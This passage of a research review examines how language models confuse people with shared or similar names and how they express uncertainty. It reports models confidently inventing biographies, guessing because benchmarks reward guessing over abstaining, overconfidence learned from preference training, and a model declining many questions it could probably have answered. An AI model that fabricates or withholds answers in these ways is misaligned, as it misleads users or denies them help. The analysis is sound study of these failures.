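| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 91.8% | 12.7% | 34.4% |

The models could find each answer easily, so the drop comes from having several people's passages together. But the drop doesn't measure merging, because the test counts an incomplete answer as wrong even if it doesn't mix people up. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 responses per model to questions on which it gave none of the right answers. GPT-3.5 declined to answer in 99% of them, often pointing out that several people had the name and asking which one the user meant. That could be the most useful reply for a user with one George Washington in mind, although the test scored it as a failure.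 Qwen declined in only 8% and often picked one person, which is riskier because the user may never learn that there were others.

These two tests used best-case passages. When Lee and colleagues used a real search program to find five passages for each question, an average of only about 1.2 were among those they had identified as containing an answer. When a user asks about a shared name, the model may therefore be given one person's page, several people's pages, or no relevant page.

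### When a name is the only label

Merging can also happen when a model is given no documents. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski built GPTKB 2.0, a knowledge base made entirely of facts that GPT-5.1 supplied from memory (*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, 2026). They started by asking for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then asked about each entity in those facts, and so on. The result has 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million entities.

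Earlier projects of this kind used an entity's name as its label, so when two entities shared a name, their facts went into one entry. The researchers estimate that labelling by name would have merged 131,990 of their entities with others. For example, facts about the film *Munich* would have gone into the entry for the German city.

As a remedy, they store a one-sentence description with every entity. If a new fact lists Munich as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, a second model compares the fact with the stored description of Munich as a city and creates a new entry for the film. Later requests for facts include the description to specify which Munich the model should describe. When many entities share a name, a further check compares the new entity's description with those of other entities with exactly the same name. The finished knowledge base has separate entries for 309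 entities called "Faculty of Law".

The researchers checked 100 cases in which the system had linked a name to an existing entity of the same name, and two were wrong. In one, the model had named Eleonora Gonzaga as an influence on Guidobaldo II della Rovere, Duke of Urbino. She was his mother, who lived from 1493 to 1550, but the system linked her name to another Eleonora Gonzaga, who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. The stored description mentioned that marriage and the fact about her influence named the duke, but the model had to know when he lived to notice the mismatch.

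Two errors in 100 is a low rate, but the system made about 5.7 million links to existing entities while working through the first 500,000. If even one in a thousand was wrong, more than 5,000 facts would be about the wrong entity.

### How much detail identifies the right one

Scientific papers offer a larger test of how well a few extra words distinguish things with the same name. Researchers often give a method a short name and start the paper's title with it, as in "PRISM: ...". Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, found 148 AI-related papers whose titles begin with PRISM in any capitalization, 120 with TRACE and 108 with SAGE. Of 144,523 papers with such a name, 19.5% shared it with at least one other. The chance that two papers on different topics had the same name was 4.33 times as high in 2026 as in 2020–2022.

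The researchers searched for 1,400 papers with shared names and 1,400 similar papers with unique names, using the name and three words from the paper's abstract as each query. A keyword search of titles ranked the right paper first for 59.4% of the shared names and 85.1% of the unique ones. A neural search of titles and abstracts did so for 87.9% and 94.8%. Most of the gap closed once the search also covered abstracts, but the three words came from those same abstracts, which made the task easier than it would be for a reader working from memory.

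When the search only had to choose among papers with the same name, keyword matching found the right one 30.8% of the time from the name alone and 70.6% of the time with the three extra words. A language model that ranked the titles using the same words was right 89.2% of the time.

Details help less when namesakes are otherwise similar. In pairs of papers with the same name, the keyword search chose correctly 80.0% of the time if the papers were on different topics and 66.9% if they were on the same one. Two papers called AutoInit both describe ways to set a neural network's starting weights, and the three query words, "exploding", "initialization" and "vanishing", fit either paper. For people, an occupation would distinguish a schoolteacher from a pilot but not two schoolteachers from the same state.

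### Keeping a distinguishing detail with each claim

Fact-checkers who split a biography into single statements lose the details that identify its subject. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, tried to restore them. In their example, a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. That claim looks true if a checker compares it with a page about a different Ann Jansson, so it should read "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal".

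They call this kind of claim a molecular fact. It must identify its subject without the surrounding text and add as little detail as possible. Each added detail is one more thing the source has to support. If the claim also gave the footballer's date of birth and club, an accurate page that left out the date would not support it, and the checker might reject a true claim.

The method uses GPT-4 in two steps. In the first, the model identifies the subject of the claim and checks its training knowledge for several people with that name. If it finds them, it chooses a kind of detail that distinguishes them, such as profession, birth year or place. In the second, it rewrites the claim to include that detail, taken from the original text.

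Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 claims from the biographies that Chiang and Lee's checkers had scored. They compared molecular facts with single facts and with two simpler ways of rewriting single facts, one of which was a prompt from SAFE, an existing fact-checking system. An automatic checker compared each claim's wording with the Wikipedia pages of everyone who had the name. A verdict counted as right only if it matched the human verdict and relied on the right person's page. The last two columns come from a manual review of 25 claims per method.

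| Wording of the claim | Right verdict, all claims | Right verdict, unsupported claims | Still ambiguous | More detail than needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact, unchanged | 68.7% | 22.4% | not reviewed | not reviewed |
| SAFE prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 76% | 0% |
| Simple rewriting | 76.2% | 33.6% | 28% | 56% |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% | 24% | 24% |

All three ways of adding context helped. Simple rewriting had the highest overall score, but it beat molecular facts by only 1.5 points, or about 11 claims. Molecular facts did best on the unsupported claims, which matter most for catching merged biographies. The percentages imply that the checker caught 45 of about 116 unsupported claims with molecular facts and 26 with unchanged claims, so even the best method missed most of them.

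Simple rewriting can also add unnecessary detail that causes claims to be wrongly rejected, which these scores do not measure. In a separate test on claims from ChatGPT's answers, Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that supported a claim's main point but left out one added detail. They estimated that such wrong rejections could affect 9.6% of claims after simple rewriting, compared with 1.7% with the SAFE prompt. They did not test molecular facts this way.

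The method's first step depends on GPT-4 identifying ambiguous names. That is reasonable for AmbigBio, where every person has a Wikipedia article. If a model had never learned of the schoolteacher, it would treat a claim about Emelia Earhart as unambiguous and would probably leave out her occupation. For obscure people, it would be safer to add a detail whether or not the model has learned of a namesake, though some claims would then be longer than necessary.

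## What 36 models know about little-documented people

Adding an occupation to a claim helps a model pick out the right person only if the model knows something about that person. Li and Shi tested 36 models, from one with four billion parameters up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on what they remember without retrieval about 4,685 people, organisations and works. An entity's NameRank score is the share of those models that can state a specific, true fact about it. The test guards against mix-ups between identical names but does not count those mix-ups, and it does not deliberately include similar names.

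### How NameRank scores an answer

Li and Shi asked every model one question about each entity. They asked what the model knew about a named person and included the short description of the person's role, employer and field, such as a professor of mathematics at MIT working on partial differential equations. The description never mentioned works, dates or discoveries. They also told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recognise the name.

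Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged the answers using a reference text about the right person. It counted an answer as recognition only if it included at least one fact that was true of that exact person, hard to guess, and absent from the description. The judge could use anything it knew to reject a claim, but could accept only claims it could verify.

Suppose the question were about Emelia Earhart, "who was a schoolteacher in Nebraska".

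| Answer | Recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | No | It contains no fact |
| She taught children in Nebraska | No | The question already gave this |
| She flew the Atlantic alone in 1932 | No | This is true of the pilot |
| She won a teaching award | No | The model made it up, and the judge cannot verify it |
| She ran the village library | Yes | It is true, specific and not in the question |

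An accurate biography of the pilot would therefore score zero, the same as "unknown". A low score shows that few models know a person, but not whether the others answered "unknown", invented details or described a namesake. Because one true fact is enough to count as recognition, an answer that credited the schoolteacher with both the library and the Atlantic flight could pass, unless the judge decided that it was about the pilot. Li and Shi do not report how often this happened.

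To measure what guessing alone would score, the researchers also asked about invented people and things, with equally plausible descriptions and reference texts. The average score was 0.01. Invented papers averaged 0.06 because a descriptive title lets a model guess some of the contents. The researchers chose names that did not appear on the web, so the invented people had no famous namesakes, and we cannot tell from their scores whether the judge sometimes credits an obscure person with a famous one's facts.

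### Scores for people with little written about them

| Group | Average score | Models out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 | 35 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 | 33 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 | 20 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 | 14 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 | 4 |
| Authors listed on the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 | 4 |
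| Authors listed on the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 | 3 |
| Invented people and things | 0.01 | fewer than 1 |

The working researchers had between 500 and 30,000 citations each, which makes them far better documented than most people, but most models could not state a specific fact about the average member of the group. Only about four of the 36 models could state anything about a typical Olympiad gold medalist besides the medal.

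Although millions of people have used GPT-5, the models recognised almost none of the people listed as authors on its system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Li and Shi checked whether some models were too old to have seen the list. Models whose training data ended before the card came out recognised 5% of the authors, and later models recognised 4%. For the DeepSeek-V3 authors, the figure rose from 1% to 12%, but it rose by 35 percentage points for comparison groups that had been well documented all along, so the DeepSeek rise probably reflects better models more than the report itself. Models seem to learn very little about a person from one appearance in a long list of names.

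Li and Shi argue that models learn about people mainly through named things that other people write about. Tianshou, a software library, scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. The creation outscored its creator in seven of ten such pairs. They chose these pairs by hand, so the proportion may not hold more widely. But the pattern suggests that models will often answer questions about an obscure person's best-known work better than questions about the person.

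### What the description and the judge contribute

The description removes most of the ambiguity in a shared name. Someone who types only a name into a chatbot provides no description, so NameRank probably overstates how often models would identify an obscure person in ordinary use.

To test whether a more specific description would help, Li and Shi named something that each of 11 people had created. The average score fell by 0.01, but at least nine of the 11 already scored 0.58 or more, which left limited room for improvement. Weng, the least known, gained 0.11, or about four more models.

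*NameRank the model knows your project not you* reports a larger gain. Its author, Jarrett Ye, created FSRS, an algorithm that schedules flashcard reviews, and tried the test on himself. Of 37 models, 14 recognised him, and 28 did so once the question called him the creator of FSRS. Some of the extra models may have recognised only the algorithm and received credit for describing it. This is a single case, but it suggests that naming a person's work can help when the work is much better known than the person.

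The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Li and Shi gave the same 538 answers to three judges.

| Group | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Working researchers | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 system card authors | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

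All three judges ranked these groups in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores. With GPT-5.1 as judge, the score for working researchers falls by more than half. A judge may also reject true facts about the least-documented people because it cannot verify them. The reference text for some of these people came from a language model with web search, which could itself have included a namesake's details. Li and Shi checked a sample of reference texts and found few errors, most of them slightly wrong dates.

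### Larger models and obscure facts

Li's earlier benchmark, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measures how knowledge of obscure facts grows with model size. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, which Li set using six reference models ordered from weak to strong. For example, a question went into the third tier if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not, and into the seventh if none of the six answered it correctly.

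Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy followed a straight line against the logarithm of size:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy, and each doubling added about five. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. On the hardest tier, even the best models answered 22% to 28% of the questions correctly.

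Li also used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models such as GPT-5.5, but these estimates are much less reliable. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although his paper said it did not, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that he had produced the work with AI agents in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He has since revised the scoring and removed many ambiguous questions. The link between size and knowledge held under every scoring rule he listed in his reply, though it was weaker under some.

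### "Unknown" or a confident wrong answer

When they did not know someone, some models in the NameRank test often answered "unknown", while the others always produced a confident biography. Li and Shi's paper does not give rates for each model, but it counts 43,831 answers in which a model neither refused nor recognized the entity. If that count covers all 4,685 entities, the models refused about 40,000 times, so they answered anyway in slightly more than half of the cases in which they showed no knowledge. Some of those answers only repeated the description.

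Wrong biographies can look much like correct ones. Li and Shi scored how similar in meaning each answer was to the reference text, with 1 meaning identical. Correct answers averaged 0.88 and wrong ones 0.80, but the scores overlapped too much to separate the two groups. The most misleading cases were entirely made-up biographies of little-known researchers with common names.

For each model, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* divides the number of wrong answers on the three hardest tiers by the total number of wrong answers and refusals. A high result means that the model usually guesses when it does not know.

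| Models | Wrong answers as a share of all failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 98–99% |
| Small Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Claude models, average | 11% |
| Small GPT-5 models (nano and mini) | 3–4% |

Declining to answer can also lower a model's accuracy. On questions in the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15%. Overall accuracy was 51.1% for Sonnet 4 and 72.6% for 3.7 Sonnet. Li thinks Sonnet 4 could probably have correctly answered many of the questions it declined, though the test cannot confirm this.

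Neither benchmark separates invented facts from facts about other people. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked models for a biography of himself and checked every claim. The paper's text mentions 29 models, but its results list 33, of which 13 made no errors. Others gave him the wrong birth year, the wrong doctoral supervisor or awards he never won. One credited him with RepairThemAll, a tool that his former students built without him.

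Monperrus knows of nobody else with his name, so these errors are unlikely to come from a namesake. The RepairThemAll error resembles the one James Keene alleges, in which a model may have mixed up facts about people who appear in the same texts. The test covers one answer per model about one man, and a short, vague answer has fewer chances to be wrong.

### Asking models which name they know better

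Li and Shi also tested whether models can report what they know. They showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3,350 pairs of entities, drawn from 400 real and 30 invented ones, and asked which entity in each pair the model knew more specific facts about. A model could also answer that it knew both equally or neither.

To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength s:

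P(A chosen over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose A 75% of the time. Li and Shi used a version that also allows for ties.

The rankings mostly reflected general fame. Each of the three models' rankings correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with the number of panel models that knew the entity, but at only −0.09 to 0.04 with the model's own scores on entities it knew. The three rankings correlated with one another at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that the models were reporting how well known a name is in general, not what they themselves knew.

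The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. The researchers measured a model's knowledge by how much of the reference text one answer covered, which depends on what the text happens to include. They acknowledge that these scores are a poor way to compare a model's knowledge of different entities. Other results suggest that the models had some sense of their own knowledge. When a model knew only one of the two entities, it chose that one 63% to 74% of the time and the unknown one 9% to 14%. Even when the unknown entity was more famous, the models claimed to know it better in at most 9% of cases, though each model had only 14 to 69 such pairs.

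The models claimed to know an invented entity better than a real one they knew in only one of 684 pairs. When both entities were invented, the models answered "neither" 95% to 100% of the time. The models Wang and Song tested more often claimed to know of someone with an invented name, but that test asked about one name at a time and gave no description.

Li and Shi's invented names were unlike any known person's, so the result is weak evidence about how models handle a name like Emelia Earhart. If a person's familiarity to a model depends mostly on fame, an obscure person may seem familiar because a famous person has the same name, just as the internal recognition signals might wrongly respond to a similar name.

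### Common names

Common names also made some benchmark questions ambiguous. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* included 345 questions that gave only a computer scientist's name and field, and asked for their subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Li tried to avoid ambiguous names by excluding two-character Chinese names and names with a single initial. A later check found 59 names that also belonged to another researcher with at least 100 citations at a different institution. Using a threshold of 50 citations, Sturb and LawrenceC counted 86 ambiguous names, a quarter of the total.

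The source data also contained mistaken identities. For 16 of the names Li first collected, OpenAlex, the catalogue of researchers he used, listed a computer scientist who did not exist. The profile belonged to someone with the same name in another field, such as a chemist or a radiologist. Li replaced these names with researchers he could verify.

Citation counts and a related measure, the h-index, explained about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised a researcher. Li attributes much of the rest to three factors: whether the researcher is connected with a widely used named tool or method, how much people write online about the subfield, and how unusual the researcher's name is. Eric Mitchell, who led work on a well-known training method called DPO, is an example of someone with a common name. Web searches for it mostly return a film director and other professionals. But 57%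 of models recognised him, well above the average for researchers in the test, so his case is weak evidence that sharing a name made models less likely to recognise him.

Li reports a much larger effect for East Asian names. Models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian surnames and 44.6% of those with unusual names, after he adjusted for citations. Several problems make the size of this gap doubtful:

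- Li's group includes two-character names and names with a single initial, the types his filter was supposed to exclude, and he does not say how many people are in it.
- The analysis covers all 345 researchers, including the 59 with ambiguous names. A model might know one researcher with the name and lose credit because the question meant another.
- OpenAlex sometimes credits one researcher with a namesake's citations. Yan Jiao appeared to have 46,000 citations but only 6% recognition, because the citations belonged to someone else. Such errors make people with common names look less recognised than their citations would predict.

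The NameRank paper repeats the twofold gap without measuring it again. It reports that computer science faculty in the United States scored 0.64 and those in China 0.33, but the sample from China had only eight people, and the comparison is by place of work, not by name. A disadvantage for common East Asian names is plausible, but these studies cannot separate the effect of sharing a name from that of having less written about one's work in English.

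*Who's in the weights?*, a small experiment on 291 people, asked 13 models to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they knew each person. German footballers who shared their exact names with several other notable people scored slightly lower than equally famous ones with unique names. The scores measure stated confidence, so they do not show whether the models identified the right footballer.

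The confidence scores came from In the Weights, a public website where people can look up their own names. According to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*, the site's creators warn that common names often give worse results and that typos lower a person's score. The warning about typos is the only evidence here on near-identical names. It suggests that models are less likely to recognise a person whose name is misspelled, but it doesn't show whether they confuse someone whose real name looks like a misspelling with the better-known person.

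## How to express uncertainty about a sparsely documented entity

Suppose the local historian asks a chatbot, "Where did Emelia Earhart study?" The schoolteacher she means trained at a teachers' college in Kearney, Nebraska (another invented detail). The pilot Amelia Earhart attended Columbia University for a time. The chatbot may be unsure which woman the historian means, where that woman studied, or both. A good answer makes clear what the chatbot is unsure about.

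Most research on how models express uncertainty concerns facts, and most research on ambiguous questions concerns identical names or vague descriptions. Nobody appears to have tested how a model should word an answer about someone whose name nearly matches a famous one, so any recommendation about how to answer questions on Emelia Earhart is an inference from those studies.

### Doubt about the person and doubt about the fact

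Identity uncertainty is doubt about which entity a name refers to. Attribute uncertainty is doubt about a fact once the entity is clear. Suppose the historian has mentioned Nebraska, and the chatbot puts the chance that she means the schoolteacher at 60%. The other 40% is the chance that she means the pilot and has misspelled the name. Suppose also that the chatbot has one source on the schoolteacher's training and thinks it 90% likely to be right. If an answer about the wrong person counts as wrong, the chance that "She studied in Kearney" is right is

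P(right person) × P(right fact, given the right person) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

The chatbot assigns the fact a fairly high probability, but its answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Adding "probably" doesn't help much, because a reader will take "She probably studied in Kearney" as doubt about the college rather than about whether the chatbot has the right person.

Separating the two numbers also shows what would improve the answer. Perfect evidence about the schoolteacher's college would raise the chance from 0.54 to only 0.60, while learning that the historian means the schoolteacher would raise it to 0.90. Asking the historian which woman she means can therefore help more than any further research on the schoolteacher.

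Models may be especially bad at estimating the chance that they have identified the right person. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes presumptive grounding, in which a model overestimates the chance that it has understood what the user means. If the chatbot put the chance that it had the right person at 0.95 instead of 0.6, it would estimate that its answer had about a 0.86 chance of being right and give it without hesitation, though the real chance would still be 0.54. A name's seeming familiar to the model doesn't prevent this error, since Li and Shi found that models' reports of which names they know mostly follow fame.

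### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025), is the best-known account of why models answer when they should not. It starts with questions about its first author, Adam Kalai. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for his birthday, despite being told to answer only if it knew. Three chatbots were also asked for the title of his dissertation. All three got the title and the year wrong, and DeepSeek placed the degree at Harvard while Llama placed it at MIT.

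Their account has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them by seeing them. Birthdays are the standard example. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate of a pretrained model:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate is the share whose question appears exactly once with an answer. W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. If 20% of 100 million examples are singletons, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ.

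The number of facts that appear only once in the training text helps estimate how many never appear. Alan Turing devised the underlying method, in which the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be one not seen before. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a related bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extends it to cover questions and answers such as "I don't know".

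The schoolteacher's college might appear in only one obituary, so the bound is relevant to her, but only loosely. It applies to the average over many facts, so a model might still get this one right. A place of study is also less arbitrary than a birthday, since someone who taught in Nebraska probably trained nearby. And the theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer apart from "I don't know", so it covers doubt about the fact but not about the person, and it does not explain why a wrong answer would describe the pilot.

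Models also make mistakes about facts that are not rare. They are notorious for inventing titles of books and papers, even though real titles often appear repeatedly on web pages, in lists of publications and in announcements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the cause in such cases may be how a neural network represents information, which makes it less reliable than a database.

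The bound also applies only before the later stages of training. A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, so OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The second part of the account is that models don't decline more often because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore raises its expected score by guessing. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

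On SimpleQA, one such test, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Under the same scoring, the chatbot would average 0.54 points for answering "Kearney" and get none for asking the historian which Earhart she meant.

### A rule for when to answer

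Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher, so a model that wants the best score should follow the instruction. At t = 0.75 an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the 2026 paper gives 3.)

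Besides answering plainly or declining, the chatbot can tell the historian, "If you mean the Nebraska schoolteacher, she studied in Kearney." This makes no claim about whom the historian means, so a grader can judge it only on where the schoolteacher studied, a fact in which the chatbot has a confidence of 0.9.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Plain answer (0.54) | Conditional answer (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
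| 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.60 | 0.00 |

At t = 0.75, the plain answer has an expected score of 0.54 − 3 × 0.46 = −0.84, so the chatbot would do better to say nothing. The conditional answer has an expected score of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6.

That comparison favors the conditional answer by giving it full marks even when the historian meant the pilot and learned nothing useful. A stricter grader could treat the answer as an abstention in that case, which would lower its expected score to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, still better than declining. The chatbot could also add a sentence about the pilot. If it is certain that the pilot attended Columbia, and the grader looks only at the part about the woman the historian meant, the two-part answer has an expected score of 0.36 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76.

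Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating how answers are scored changes which methods look good. They gave four frontier models from late 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and declines if they don't.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Same, with safeguard | Score when told that an error costs 1 | Same, with safeguard |
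|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, which would discourage a developer from using it, but it raised every score when the question stated a penalty for errors. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, despite being told this. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

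The scheme has two acknowledged limits. Real users rarely state a threshold, and sorting answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves no place for "I would guess". Graders could also reasonably put a conditional answer, such as one beginning "If you mean the schoolteacher", in any of the three groups. A developer training a model to answer this way would therefore need a test that recognises conditional answers.

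### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

The rule works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. This match, called calibration, tends to be good after pretraining and worse after further training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions until reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also reports that certainty matches accuracy less closely in models trained to follow instructions. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* cites a study in which every model tested expressed more confidence than its accuracy justified.

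Training on human preferences may be part of the cause. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models learn to produce those answers. These preferences don't show whether a hedge makes people more careful about relying on an answer, or whether people can tell doubt about a person from doubt about a fact.

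*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) distinguishes how uncertain a model is from how uncertain its wording sounds, and attributes overconfident errors to a mismatch between the two. Matching the wording to the model's uncertainty is a sensible goal, but it requires a way to measure that uncertainty. The paper uses semantic entropy, which can miss cases of mistaken identity.

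### When every sample agrees

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the usual procedure. The system samples K answers and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Dividing by log K puts the result on a scale from 0, when all the answers agree, to 1, when all differ. *HalluScan* treats a high value as a sign of possible hallucination and a low one as a sign that the answer has a factual basis. The table shows this calculation, using natural logarithms, for ten invented samples of the chatbot's answer to the historian.

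| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | On a scale of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different colleges | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| Six "Kearney", four "Columbia" | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Ten "Kearney" | 0 | 0 |
| Ten "Columbia" | 0 | 0 |
| Ten "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The method catches a model that makes up a new college each time. But a model that always takes "Emelia" for a misspelling will answer "Columbia" ten times and score the same as a model that answers correctly ten times. Its answers agree because they are true of the pilot. The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment has the same weakness, since two answers about the wrong woman are consistent with each other.

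This blind spot is large even for questions unrelated to names. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that stayed the same in every sample were wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* (2025) both measured certainty by semantic entropy and found confident errors in Mistral models. They found even more at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers vary less. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) notes that Farquhar and colleagues' original paper on semantic entropy treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem that the method does not target.

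The right answer sometimes has a fair chance of appearing if a system takes enough samples. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point where each settled on an answer. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model, the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at that point. If "Kearney" had a probability of 0.2 in every sample, ten independent samples would all miss it about 11% of the time. At 0.02, they would all miss it about 82% of the time. So if a model favors the pilot strongly enough, "Kearney" will probably not appear in any of ten samples.

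Rewording the question is a different test. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a semantic illusion as an error that disappears on at least one rewording with the same meaning, and a confabulation as one that survives every rewording. (Semantic entropy researchers use "confabulation" almost the opposite way, for wrong answers that vary.) The rewordings may not add hints, so "Which college did Emelia Earhart attend?" is allowed but "Where did the schoolteacher Emelia Earhart study?" is not. A confusion caused by the name would probably survive, because every permitted version contains the same name.

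In the row with six "Kearney" and four "Columbia" answers, the score suggests that the model is unsure of the facts, but each college is right for one of the two women. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) deals with this by looking at possible readings of a question instead of answers to it. Its prompt has a model rewrite an ambiguous question as at least two clear ones, and lists ambiguous references to entities first among the kinds of ambiguity to look for. The historian's question might become one about the schoolteacher and one about the pilot.

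This helps only if the model can identify the schoolteacher as a possible match. Otherwise it will probably respond that the question needs no clarification. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) has a similar limit. It prompts a model to mark the ambiguous words in a question, and its first criterion is a name that belongs to "two or more well-known entities", so a name shared by one famous person and one obscure person doesn't qualify.

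### Wording the answer

The chatbot can word its reply in several ways, which address different doubts.

| Form | Sample wording | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Do you mean Emelia Earhart, the Nebraska schoolteacher, or Amelia Earhart, the pilot?" | Person |
| List the candidates | "The schoolteacher Emelia Earhart studied in Kearney, Nebraska. The pilot Amelia Earhart attended Columbia University." | Person |
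| Answer conditionally | "If you mean the Nebraska schoolteacher, she studied in Kearney." | Person |
| Answer more coarsely | "She trained as a teacher in Nebraska." | Fact |
| Describe the sources | "According to one local obituary, she studied in Kearney. I found nothing to confirm it." | Mostly fact |
| Abstain | "I don't know where she studied." | Either, without saying which |

Asking the historian which person she means gives the same average score as a two-part answer covering both. If she means the schoolteacher, the chatbot can answer with 90% confidence, and if she means the pilot, it can answer with certainty. With a three-point penalty for each error, the average is 0.76. The only difference is that asking takes an extra exchange and the two-part answer takes an extra sentence.

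Models seem to rarely ask clarifying questions, even when they recognise that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found this pattern on 575 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a collection that lists the possible readings of each question and their answers. It tested separately whether models could tell that a question was ambiguous and whether they asked about it, answered directly or refused. The questions had 2,460 readings in total, about 4.3 each, so listing an answer for every reading would often take a paragraph.

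Training can make a model ask for clarification more often. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small model to do this when it answers from a collection of documents. People wrote deliberately vague questions, such as one about the opening hours of "the park" when the documents covered Wilder Ranch State Park, Sampson State Park and others. These questions gave no name, and the documents supplied the candidates. But a chatbot that has never come across the schoolteacher has no such list of candidates to ask about.

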